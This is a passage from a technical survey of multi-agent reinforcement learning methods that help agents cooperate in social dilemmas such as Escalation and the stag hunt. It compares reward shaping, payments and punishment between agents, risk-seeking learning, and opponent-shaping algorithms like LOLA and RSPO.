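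The other two games also differed in whether one prosocial agent was enough. One could be enough in Harvest, because random movement often brings an agent to a ripe plant, and an agent whose partner waits easily learns to wait too. Having one helped little in Markov Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearer agent. Early in training, that agent tends to step on the stag alone and lose reward, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. If both agents are prosocial, the partner also has a reason to come and prevent the loss.

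### What prosociality can cost

The first of three drawbacks that Peysakhovich and Lerer name is exploitation in games with greed, where a prosocial agent may keep cooperating with a partner that gains by defecting. Defecting brings no such gain in the game Escalation, but a prosocial agent can still lose points there.

A partner that doesn't adapt can cause this. Suppose the partner follows the light 40% of the time and never improves. After four joint steps at k = 0.9, p* is 0.39 for an agent with α = 0.5, so its training objective favours continuing. The agent's own expected reward from that step is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3.6 = −1.76 points, while leaving would earn it 0. Giving up that reward is worthwhile only if it teaches the partner to follow more often.

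The third drawback is that when an agent's actions barely affect its partner, the partner's reward mostly adds noise, which slows learning. This probably matters little in two-player Escalation, where each agent's move largely determines the other's reward.

They also advise against setting α above 0.5. An agent that weighs its partner's reward more heavily than its own may give up more than its partner gains.

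More recent work suggests that agents often don't need to weigh all rewards equally. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the largest share of its own reward that each agent could keep while the group still learned to cooperate. Each agent divided the rest equally among the others. Training began with selfish agents, and sharing increased in stages, so the agents had to leave a selfish equilibrium.

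In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. Total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. Equal weighting would leave each agent a seventh of its own reward, so at 29% each agent still counts its own reward about 2.5 times as heavily as any one partner's. In Clean Up, where agents must clean a river for apples to grow, the threshold was between 25% and 29%.

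Willis and colleagues then trained new groups without the gradual increase in sharing. In both games, agents at the threshold did better than agents given an equal share of the team's reward, possibly because team rewards make it harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped. The percentages don't carry over to Escalation because these games contain greed, but the results still show that more sharing isn't always better. The Escalation calculation suggests starting with a high α and lowering it as the agents become reliable, which Peysakhovich and Lerer didn't test.

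### Randomising the rewards

Prosociality changes the rewards in one particular way. Tang and colleagues try many changes at random and keep whichever produces the best policy for the original game. Their method, reward-randomised policy gradient, has five steps:

1. Write the game's reward as a sum of a few features, each multiplied by a weight.
2. Draw N new sets of weights at random.
3. Train a separate pair of agents with policy gradient on each set.
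4. Test all the pairs in the original game and choose the best.
5. If necessary, continue training that pair on the original rewards.

In the one-round stag hunt, the random weights are simply the four payoffs. The theorem for this case assumes that each payoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and that each agent's initial probability of hunting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After N draws, at least one pair has found the hunting equilibrium with a probability of at least

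1 − 0.6ᴺ

This gives 92% for five draws and 99.4% for ten. The formula doesn't include the size of the original penalty, because no agent trains on it before the fine-tuning in step 5. With ordinary policy gradient, a penalty of 100 for hunting alone limits the success rate of each attempt to at most 2%.

The theorem's constant seems slightly too favourable. Its proof assumes that if both agents start to hunt more often, they will end up hunting together. But in a quarter of draws, the random payoffs reward each agent for doing the opposite of its partner, and the pair ends up with one hunter and one non-hunter. With exact updates, a draw succeeds with probability 3/8, so the formula should be 1 − 0.625ᴺ. That gives 99.1% for ten draws, so the main conclusion still holds.

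In the ten-round stag hunt with a payoff of −50 for hunting alone, agents trained on the original rewards earned 20 points. Agents trained with a payoff of 4 for hunting together and 0 for everything else earned about 75 points in the same game. Agents trained on some other reward draws lost more than 450 points, so the method needs the test in step 4.

### Training Escalation without its penalty

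For Escalation, Tang and colleagues use two features: whether both agents are on the lit square, and how many joint steps the pair has completed. The original game weights these features [1, −0.9]. Training with weights of [1, 0], which removes the penalty, produced the policy with the highest payoff in the original game, so they skipped the final stage of training. The experiment used three seeds.

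Without the penalty, following the light is never worse than leaving. Even with a random partner, each attempt earns 0.25 points on average at every length, so agents no longer learn from the second joint step to stop. A pair that learns to follow the light for the whole episode remains in equilibrium when the penalty returns, because neither agent gains by leaving.

The result suggests that the penalty is the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that agents can learn to take the risk, because these agents never faced it. They had no reason to consider how reliable their partner was. But as calculated earlier, never stopping does badly even with a partner that fails only 10% of the time. The experiment also skipped the final stage, so it doesn't show whether the cooperation would survive further training with the penalty restored.

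The method requires a designer who knows the parts of the reward and can change them separately. In Escalation, someone with that knowledge could guess that the penalty was the problem and remove it. Random search is more useful when the right change isn't obvious.

In Monster-Hunt, removing the penalty for meeting the monster alone and the reward for apples led agents to wait together in a corner, which is cooperative but not optimal. When agents were instead rewarded for meeting the monster alone, they learned the best policy, chasing it together, in some runs and learned to wait in the corner in others. They learned the best policy every time only after further training on the original rewards.

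Agar.io gives better evidence on whether cooperation survives when the original rewards return. Tang and colleagues varied two things there: the bonus for eating the other learning agent, and whether the agents shared their rewards. These are the results for the aggressive setting, where an agent loses no points when its partner eats it:

| Rewards used in training | Reward | Joint hunts | Attacks on partner |
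|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Original, shared equally | 4.62 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| No bonus for eating the partner, shared equally | 5.07 | 2.33 | 0.35 |
| No bonus for eating the partner, not shared | 5.97 | 1.60 | 0.52 |
| Same as the row above, then original rewards | 8.91 | 2.04 | 0.90 |

Sharing rewards didn't by itself lead the agents to hunt together. An agent earned a bonus for eating the other, and being eaten carried no penalty, so with shared rewards both agents gained when one ate the other. The smaller agent learned to wait in a corner to be eaten. Removing the bonus did lead to joint hunting.

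Joint hunting became more frequent when the bonus returned in the last row. Many of the attacks were now part of an exchange in which the agents took turns splitting into smaller cells and letting their partner eat some of them. Agents trained on the original rewards from the start had nearly the same incentives but hardly ever hunted together. The starting point of training can therefore matter as much as the final rewards, even in a game that rewards betraying a partner.

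### Payments between agents

The methods so far need a designer who controls the training rewards. Another approach lets the agents transfer rewards to each other or impose fines. The table shows how four versions would affect the critical belief for the next step in Escalation if they worked as intended. The last column gives examples for k = 0.9.

| Change to the rewards | Critical belief | After ten joint steps |
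|---|---|---|
| None | kL / (kL + 1) | 0.90 |
| Gift that doesn't depend on the partner's move | kL / (kL + 1) | 0.90 |
| Payment of b for following the light | (kL − b) / (kL + 1) | 0.80 if b = 1 |
| Swap of the two agents' rewards after one leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Fine of δ for leaving a willing partner | kL / (kL + 1 + δ) | 0.87 if δ = 0.4 |

Researchers have published methods corresponding to all four, but the papers below test none of them with a penalty that grows with the streak.

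**Gifts.** Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, 2021) let each agent give away 10 points as it chose its move. They trained deep Q-networks on the one-round stag hunt with payoffs of 2 for hunting together and 1 for playing safe. The table gives the share of 1,024 runs that ended in joint hunting and the Escalation streak with the same p* at k = 0.9.

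| Payoff for hunting alone | p* | Equivalent streak | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | About 3 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.88 | About 8 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.92 | About 12 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

In a ten-round game with the −6 payoff, gifts raised the success rate from 0% to 19.7%. Most runs still failed in every version of the stag hunt.

Wang and colleagues explain that early gifts make hunting less risky. But an agent receives the gift whether it hunts or plays safe, so the gift doesn't change which move is better. Its benefit has to come from the learning process. Policy gradient, for instance, makes an agent repeat moves that beat its average reward more often. Giving gifts lowers that average, so hunting can become more frequent even when it earns less than playing safe.

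Giving always leaves the giver worse off in a single round, so trained agents stop doing it. When hunting alone was riskier, gifts had to be larger to help. In Escalation, a gift large enough for the third step might be too small for the thirteenth.

**Learned payments.** An agent could do better by paying only for helpful actions. However, *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering such payments. A payment reduces the giver's reward immediately, but the partner's behaviour may change only many episodes later.

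In the two-player version of the Escape Room game, one agent has to lose a point by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Standard independent learners never get a positive reward. If one agent gave its partner 2 points to pull the lever, both would be better off.

Yang and colleagues give each agent a separate network that rewards the other agents according to what they do. The agents play, update their policies using these added rewards, and play again. Each agent then adjusts its reward-giving network to increase its own game reward in the second round of play, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave. This requires a model of how the other agents learn. Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents reach mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when updates are exact.

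In Escalation, an agent would have to transfer reward equal to its partner's whole penalty to remove the partner's risk. After ten joint steps at k = 0.9, that is 9 points, far more than the one point the agent gains from the next step, though the transfer could still be worthwhile if it secured 40 further steps. A promise to cover the partner's loss if cooperation broke down would take less reward, because the agent would transfer nothing while both continued.

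**Exchanging reward differences.** Another weakness of fixed payments is that they don't adjust when rewards change during training. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DRIVE, which sets payments from the agents' current rewards. If an agent's latest result was at least as good as it expected, it sends its latest reward to its partner. The partner subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent then adds the difference to its reward, and the partner subtracts the difference from its own.

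In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. If the cooperator's average is also −3, the difference is −3. The exchange then gives the defector −3 and the cooperator 0, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does.

The experiments tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a 12-agent harvest game. Each experiment had 20 runs of 4,000 epochs, with ten episodes per epoch. Four schedules changed the rewards over training. One steadily increased them to five times their original size, and another shrank them to about 2%.

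Three of the schedules had little effect on cooperation under DRIVE, and cooperation recovered after brief drops under the fourth. Agents trained with an earlier method, which exchanges fixed tokens worth 1 point, cooperated much less in most of these tests, sometimes less than agents with no exchange. The token has to be at least as large as P − S, the measure of fear. In Escalation, P − S equals kL, so at k = 0.9 a token of 1 is already too small at the third joint step.

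DRIVE's tests change all the rewards by the same rule throughout an epoch, whereas in Escalation the penalty grows within an episode while the reward for a joint step stays at 1. Altmann and colleagues leave reward changes that depend on the state of the game to future work.

In Escalation, the exchange might not happen, because an agent that leaves a promising partnership gets less than it expected and so wouldn't send its reward. If it did, the partner would reply using its average reward per step. After ten joint steps and a penalty of 9, that average is (10 − 9)/11, or about 0.09 points, so the agent that left would *gain* 0.09. DRIVE uses averages to detect repeated exploitation without overreacting to single bad results, but in Escalation the damage comes in a single step.

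It also depends on honest reports. With two agents, a defector that doesn't send its reward avoids the loss completely.

**Punishment.** Fines reduce the reward for defecting, but they usually also reduce the reward of the agent that imposes them. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, try to limit that second loss. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of its partner's actions would harm it most. It then fines the partner for those actions, and the fines are larger for more harmful actions. If past fines haven't reduced defection, it punishes less often. For example, if punishment failed in three of the last four periods, the agent punishes with probability 1/4.

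They tested the method in four grid games with five seeds each. One was a four-agent stag hunt in which an agent could fine another up to 0.4 points but lost the same amount itself. The table gives the group's total reward, not counting fines.

| Game | Full method | Untrained harm predictor | Always punishes defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 0.014 | 18.959 |
| Coin game | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
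| Snowdrift game | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Nearly all of the method's effect came from identifying harmful actions. Adjusting how often to punish had little effect when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. But it did keep an agent from repeatedly giving up reward to punish scripted partners that never changed.

The size of the fine matters too. In a five-player game where each agent decides whether to contribute to a shared fund, Tang, Kong and colleagues calculated that fines above 0.1 points should favour contributing. In practice, full cooperation required a fine of 0.3 when punishment was expensive.

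In Escalation, the fine needed to hold p* at one half would be kL − 1, which grows with the streak. At k = 0.9, it would be 8 points after ten joint steps and 17 after 20. The method scales its fines only relative to the most harmful action available at the time, and never above a maximum set in advance, so a designer would have to raise that maximum as the streak grew.

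## Changing the learning algorithm

Agents can learn to cooperate in Escalation without changes to the game's rewards if their learning algorithm uses the same experience differently. Liu and colleagues achieved this by giving extra weight to good outcomes, and Zhou and colleagues by stopping agents from settling on a policy found in earlier training. An older approach, in which each agent accounts for how its partner will learn, has not yet worked in Escalation.

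### Giving more weight to good outcomes

After ten joint steps at k = 0.9, following the light with a partner that continues 80% of the time usually earns a point, but the average return is −1 because the agent loses 9 points when the partner doesn't continue. A standard Q-learner estimates only this average, not how likely each outcome is.

Liu and colleagues' method, Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policy (GRSP), learns the distribution of returns as well as the average. For each action, a network estimates quantiles of the return, from near the bottom of the range to near the top. In their ten-round stag hunt, cooperation had a lower learned average return than defection but a longer upper tail.

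GRSP then computes a second average that favours the upper quantiles. It uses Wang's transform, a formula from insurance pricing. If a bad outcome has probability τ, the transform replaces τ with

g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + λ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and a negative λ makes the agent risk-seeking. With λ = −1, the agent treats a 20% chance that the partner leaves as 3.3%, which raises the value of following the light in the example from −1 to +0.67.

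Applied to the next step in Escalation, the transform lowers the critical belief p* as follows:

| Joint steps so far (L) | Ordinary average, k = 0.9 | λ = −1, k = 0.9 | Ordinary average, k = 1.5 | λ = −1, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

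A random partner follows the light 25% of the time, which is often enough for this risk-seeking learner to attempt the second joint step, but not for an ordinary learner. The effect on GRSP is smaller than the table suggests, because GRSP's agents add the reweighted average to the ordinary average as a bonus.

GRSP also adds a bonus for actions whose returns vary widely above the median. This encourages agents to repeat actions that have occasionally worked very well, which helps when rewards are sparse.

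Both bonuses fade in proportion to √(log t / t), where t is training time. This factor falls from 0.21 at t = 100 to 0.03 at t = 10,000. The bonuses affect only which action an agent picks, not the rewards it learns from, so they don't inflate its estimates.

### Predicting the partner's actions

GRSP agents also learn to use two successive observations to predict what their partner just did. This prediction uses the same early network layers as the return estimates. After training, the agents no longer receive rewards, but they can still observe their partner's moves, so they keep updating the shared layers to predict those moves better.

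Liu and colleagues tested trained agents with cooperative partners, also trained with GRSP, and with non-cooperative partners trained with the standard method MADDPG. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes.

| Game | Cooperative partner, no prediction | Cooperative partner, prediction | Non-cooperative partner, no prediction | Non-cooperative partner, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
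| Ten-round stag hunt | 20 | 20 | −100 | 0.65 |
| Ten-round prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 20 | −5 | −1.08 |
| Monster-Hunt | 20.62 | 21.36 | −15.03 | −12.07 |
| Escalation, k = 1.5 | 9.45 | 11.3 | −0.545 | 0.175 |

In the stag hunt, a return of −100 means that agents without prediction hunted alone in every round and lost 10 points each time. If the partner always defected, a return of 0.65 means that agents with prediction hunted in fewer than one round out of ten on average.

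The losses in Escalation were much smaller because an uncooperative partner does little damage before a streak has formed. An agent that completes one joint step and is then left alone finishes with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, close to the average without prediction.

The prediction task doesn't reward caution, so it isn't obvious why better predictions should make an agent less cooperative. The shared layers may have learned to associate signs of an uncooperative partner with low returns from cooperating. Prediction worked much better in the matrix games than in Monster-Hunt, where agents that used it still lost 12 points.

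The 11.3 points earned with a cooperative partner are far below the roughly 47 that the agents could each earn by staying together. The 11.3 points could come from a single streak of about 11 steps or from several streaks with some penalties.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

- Without the bonus for variation above the median, returns fell significantly in Escalation but not in Monster-Hunt. This fits the difficulty of finding Escalation's first reward.
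- Without the risk-seeking bonus, agents learned more slowly, varied more between runs and ended with lower returns.
- Without prediction, average returns fell slightly and varied much more. These agents used no information about their partner's actions and still learned to cooperate.
- Replacing Wang's transform with a measure that counts only the best outcomes lowered returns and made training less stable.

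### Whether cooperation survives when optimism fades

Continuing together is an equilibrium in Escalation, so cooperation there can outlast the bonus. But the bonus can encourage agents to take steps that their partner's reliability doesn't justify. At k = 1.5 and L = 10, an agent that judged only by the reweighted average would continue with a partner that was 80% reliable. As the bonus fades, the reliability the agent requires rises from 70% back to 94%. If the partner hasn't become more reliable by then, the agent should stop earlier, so the longest streaks are the most likely to disappear.

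Cooperation between GRSP agents in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma is more puzzling, because defecting in the last round earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating, whatever its partner does. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 points per round and mutual defection gives 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. The agents scored a combined 40 points, so both cooperated in every round.

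Optimism can't explain cooperation in that round. It changes how much each possible partner action counts, but defecting is better whichever action the partner takes. The bonus based on variation in returns doesn't favour cooperation either, because that variation is the same for both moves.

Liu and colleagues suggest that their agents learn something like tit-for-tat. The results with non-cooperative partners partly support this, since agents with prediction cooperated in only about one round before switching. But tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium if an agent knows which round is the last, because defecting only in round ten earns 21 points instead of 20.

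If the agents can't tell which round they are in, cooperation can be stable. Against a partner that responds to any defection by defecting until the end, an agent that starts defecting in a random round and continues to defect loses 8 points on average. If the agents can tell which round they are in, they may not have trained long enough to learn the advantage of defecting in the last round, which is only 5% of their return. The training curves show that agents can reach full cooperation with five different seeds, but they don't rule out the slow unravelling that Embrey and colleagues found in people.

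### Optimism that doesn't fade

Researchers developed simpler forms of optimism much earlier. In hysteretic learning, an agent updates its estimates quickly after good results and slowly after bad ones, so a few failures don't make it stop cooperating. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that such methods are best understood as ways of selecting an equilibrium, not as general improvements in learning.

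Hysteretic learning has a simple effect on the stopping rule in Escalation. Suppose an agent counts only the next reward and its partner fails with probability e at each step. If η₊ is the learning rate for good results and η₋ the rate for bad ones, the agent's estimate stays positive on average while

L < (η₊ / η₋) × (1 − e) / (ek)

Learning ten times faster from good results therefore makes the longest acceptable streak ten times longer. With a partner that fails 10% of the time at k = 0.9, the limit rises from 10 to 100, so the agent never stops within a 50-step episode. As calculated earlier, never stopping earns less on average than stopping at ten, and at k = 1.5 it loses points overall. Optimism therefore helps a pair take its second step but can be harmful by the twentieth.

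*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives optimism a firmer mathematical basis. Its agents compare actions by the average of e^(β × value), where a larger β means more optimism. If an agent applies this rule to its own next reward in Escalation, its critical belief never rises above e^(−β), however long the streak. At β = 1, that ceiling is 0.37. After 20 joint steps at k = 0.9, the agent would continue with a partner that was only 40% reliable, at an average loss of 10.4 points.

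Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the method on tasks where agents share all rewards, the only case their theory covers. In a small grid game, the best position carried a penalty of 10 if one agent strayed. Ordinary learners mostly settled on a safer position, while optimistic learners settled on the best one. Optimistic learners had a much smaller advantage in a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, averaging 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning.

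In their theory, once every agent's policy is deterministic, the optimistic value equals the ordinary one because there is no randomness left to be optimistic about. They also prove that a deterministic policy is a resting point of their method exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. In Escalation, though, every stopping point is a Nash equilibrium, so a similar result there wouldn't guarantee long streaks.

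*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) compares agents with different levels of risk aversion in a grid version of the stag hunt. The least risk-averse agents hunted the stag and earned a combined return of about 60, while the most risk-averse agents took the hare and earned about 20. When the partner began to act unpredictably, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, but the hare hunters' returns hardly changed.

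### Ruling out policies already found

Reward-Switching Policy Optimization (RSPO), a method from Zhou and colleagues, trains a series of policies without changing the agents' attitude to risk. Each new policy must behave differently from all the earlier ones, so if the first avoids the light, the second has to do something else.

RSPO enforces this by filtering trajectories. After each episode, it calculates how likely each earlier policy would be to choose the same actions. An action that an earlier policy would take 60% of the time adds −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.5 to the episode's novelty score for that policy, while one it would take 5% of the time adds 3.0. In the grid games, RSPO accepts an episode only if its score against every earlier policy is at least 60% of what random play would typically get.

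RSPO trains the new policy on the game's ordinary rewards in accepted episodes. Early in training, it may reject most episodes, and discarding them would leave little to learn from. In rejected episodes, it instead gives the agents one bonus for actions that the earlier policies would rarely take and another for rewards that are unexpected given those policies' experience.

A policy that avoids the light never earns points from joint steps. A network trained to predict its rewards would probably predict 0 for a joint step, so the actual reward of 1 would produce a prediction error and a bonus. Because the bonus is the square of the error, being abandoned after ten joint steps at k = 0.9 could earn a bonus of 81. This bonus probably does little harm, since an episode with a long streak would usually be different enough for RSPO to accept it and apply the real penalty.

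In Escalation, averaged over three seeds, RSPO learned to cooperate for the whole episode in its second round of training. Over ten rounds, it found an average of 7.7 distinct equilibria. When Zhou and colleagues removed a smoothing step that steadies the switch between rewards, RSPO did about as well as reward randomisation, which requires knowledge of how the reward is built.

Unlike Tang and colleagues' agents, RSPO's agents trained on the full penalty once their episodes were accepted. The result is therefore better evidence that agents can keep cooperating while learning under Escalation's original rewards. It doesn't show how RSPO's agents would respond to an unreliable partner, because they trained only with each other.

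In Monster-Hunt, RSPO with its bonuses found several policies over 20 rounds: eating apples, waiting for the monster in a corner or at an edge, and chasing it together. Without any bonuses, it kept rejecting most episodes throughout training. With only the bonus for unusual actions, it never found the chase, which has the highest payoff. There are many ways to wait for the monster, and an agent can keep finding new ones without learning anything more useful.

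### Anticipating the partner's learning

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, a learning algorithm that accounts for changes in the partner's policy. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes it, a LOLA agent calculates how the partner's policy would change after the current episode, including how the agent's own behaviour would affect that change. It then adjusts its own policy to maximise its return after the partner's update.

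In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with simple policies, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. An agent has a selfish reason to cooperate now if doing so teaches its partner to cooperate later.

A single step of Escalation shows why this may not be enough. Let both agents continue with probability x, and let η be the partner's learning rate. An ordinary update changes the agent's probability of continuing in proportion to x(1 + kL) − kL. Anticipation adds two effects:

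- **Influence:** continuing more often gives the partner more reason to continue, which adds ηx(1 + kL)².
- **Drift:** if x is below p*, the partner is about to become less willing to continue, which adds the negative amount η(1 + kL)(x(1 + kL) − kL).

When L = 2, k = 0.9, η = 0.2 and both agents continue half the time, the ordinary update is −0.40, influence adds 0.78 and drift subtracts 0.22. The total is +0.16, so anticipation turns a push towards stopping into a push towards continuing. With the same parameters, if both agents continue only a quarter of the time, as untrained agents do, the ordinary update is −1.10, influence adds 0.39 and drift subtracts 0.62. The total is −1.33, so anticipation strengthens the push towards stopping.

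In general, anticipation favours continuing only if x is above half of p*. An approximation that omits the drift would always favour continuing, but might still be too weak to reverse the ordinary update.

LOLA failed to learn useful policies in both of Liu and colleagues' grid games. They attribute this to the games' greater complexity but don't isolate the cause. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes three general weaknesses of LOLA: it assumes the partner's learning rule is known, relies on derivatives that vary greatly between samples, and considers only the immediate effect on the partner's update. Sparse rewards probably make the sampling problem worse, because a batch of episodes with almost no joint steps contains little information about how to teach a partner to take them.

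LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption fails when two LOLA agents meet, because each tries to shape the other without accounting for being shaped itself. LOLA can also move away from stable fixed points of ordinary learning. In Escalation, that could in principle dislodge a pair from a short streak or a long one.

### LOLA's successors

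In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues measured how much anticipation helps by comparing ordinary policy gradient with Meta-MAPG, which can look several updates ahead. They ran both on a one-round stag hunt from 441 combinations of starting probabilities. Ordinary policy gradient led to joint hunting from 27.0% of them, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%.

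The extra successes clustered near the boundary where ordinary learning switches from failure to success. This resembles the Escalation calculation, in which anticipation can change the outcome for agents that are already fairly cooperative. Strengthening anticipation raised the success rate to 62.8%.

Shcherbinin and colleagues also separated the effect of an agent influencing its partner's learning from the effect of it anticipating its own learning. Influence explained all of the improvement in the stag hunt and most of it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where success rose from 8% to 37%. They recommend phasing out the correction once agents cooperate, because a permanent correction can shift the final policies away from an equilibrium of the original game. Phasing it out made no measurable difference in the stag hunt.

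The evidence for the method was much weaker with neural networks. In Overcooked, a cooking game that requires teamwork, the median return was zero for both the influence-only version and ordinary learning. The influence-only version had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary learning, but almost all of that average came from one of its 25 runs, which had a return of 117.

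Other successors avoid calculating the partner's update. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) treats a partner's whole learning process as one long game, in which each of the agent's moves is the policy it will use in the next episode. The agent aims for the highest total reward over many episodes, so it can accept a loss now to change the partner's behaviour much later. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), a related method called COALA-PG led an M-FOS agent to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with both agents averaging about 0.85.

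*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a simpler correction called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. The method adds the partner's advantage from the current action, weighted by the sum of the agent's own past advantages. The agent therefore becomes more likely to help its partner if the interaction has gone better than expected for the agent itself.

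This could discourage an Escalation agent from leaving after a surprisingly good streak, because leaving would be very bad for its partner. But in an established pair, each joint step is about as good as expected, so the past advantages are close to zero and the correction nearly disappears.

The most recent successor learns the update rule itself. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to adjust an agent's policy after every 20-round match. The network's training partners included copies of the agent, ordinary learners and fixed policies. Their method, DUOS, had the best average score across five games in a tournament against other learning methods.

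In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS used its influence to exploit ordinary learners, which ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When two DUOS agents met, they cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. Escalation offers no such gain from exploiting a partner.

The tournament also included a repeated stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for hunting the stag together, 3 for taking the hare while the partner hunts the stag, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. The table shows each method's score against a copy of itself, scaled so that 1 is the best tournament result and 0 the worst.

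| Method | Stag hunt score against itself |
|---|---|
| SHAPER, which is related to M-FOS | 1.00 |
| M-FOS | 0.97 |
| DUOS, trained on the prisoner's dilemma | 0.88 |
| LOLA, with a model of its partner | 0.55 |
| Ordinary learner | 0.10 |

Anticipating or influencing the partner clearly helped here, but this game is much less risky than a long Escalation streak. Lee and colleagues also found that DUOS lost its advantage in a coin-collecting grid game, where its learned rule became almost identical to ordinary policy gradient. That game has many states, as Escalation does, and they attribute the result to the simpler form of rule this required.

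In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested SHAPER in games with three to five players, including a stag hunt in which more than half of the group had to hunt. Two SHAPER agents could coordinate in a group of three but failed in larger groups. In this version, a player could share in the catch without hunting, so greed as well as fear may have contributed to the failure.

### Other ways to reach the better equilibrium

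Some recent methods succeed in every run, but on easy games. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three algorithms learned to hunt together in all 30 runs of a stag hunt. The payoffs were 5 for hunting together, 3 for taking the hare while the partner hunts, 2 for both taking the hare, and 0 for hunting alone. An agent in this game needs only 50% confidence that its partner will hunt (p* = 0.5), which is roughly what an Escalation agent needs for its second joint step at k = 0.9.

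Theoretical guarantees also exist for agents that learn only from their own payoffs. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) reviews learning rules that favour Pareto-optimal equilibria, where no other equilibrium would make one agent better off without making another worse off. The guarantees it reviews are for games without changing states, so they don't cover a penalty that depends on past cooperation.

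### What each method needs to know

The table lists what each method needs in addition to an agent's own observations and rewards.

| Method | Additional information | Result in Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward randomisation | The parts of the reward, and the ability to change them | Highest-payoff policy at k = 0.9 |
| RSPO | Policies from earlier rounds of training | Cooperation for the whole episode at k = 0.9 |
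| GRSP without prediction | None | Average return of 9.45 at k = 1.5 |
| GRSP with prediction | The partner's actions | Average return of 11.3 at k = 1.5 |
| Hysteretic learning | None | No test |
| LOLA | The partner's rewards and learning rule, and its parameters or a model of its policy | Low returns at k = 1.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Estimates of the partner's advantages | No test |
| M-FOS | The partner's policy in matrix games, or its rewards in the coin game | No test |
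| DUOS | The partner's actions, plus simulated partners for training the rule | No test |

The results show that more information about the partner doesn't guarantee better cooperation. GRSP without prediction cooperated using only an agent's own experience, while LOLA did badly with much more information. The results can't be used to rank the methods, however, because GRSP and LOLA faced a higher penalty and different rules after a break.

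The partner's parameters are normally available only to someone who trains both agents, and that person could often use simpler methods, such as training each agent partly on its partner's reward. Without them, LOLA can fit a model to the partner's past actions, which are easy to obtain in Escalation because agents usually see each other's positions. LOLA still has to assume how the partner learns.

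Agents that cooperate well with their training partner may also fail with an agent from another training run. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which two runs each produce a perfect pair, but an agent from one run scores zero with an agent from the other because they learned different conventions. The same could happen between RSPO agents that learned different stopping points. If an agent that learned to stop at 12 met one that stops at eight, it would try for a ninth step alone and lose 7.2 points at k = 0.9. GRSP's prediction task lets an agent keep adjusting after training, but Liu and colleagues tested it in Escalation only with partners that were broadly cooperative or uncooperative, not with partners that had learned a different stopping point.
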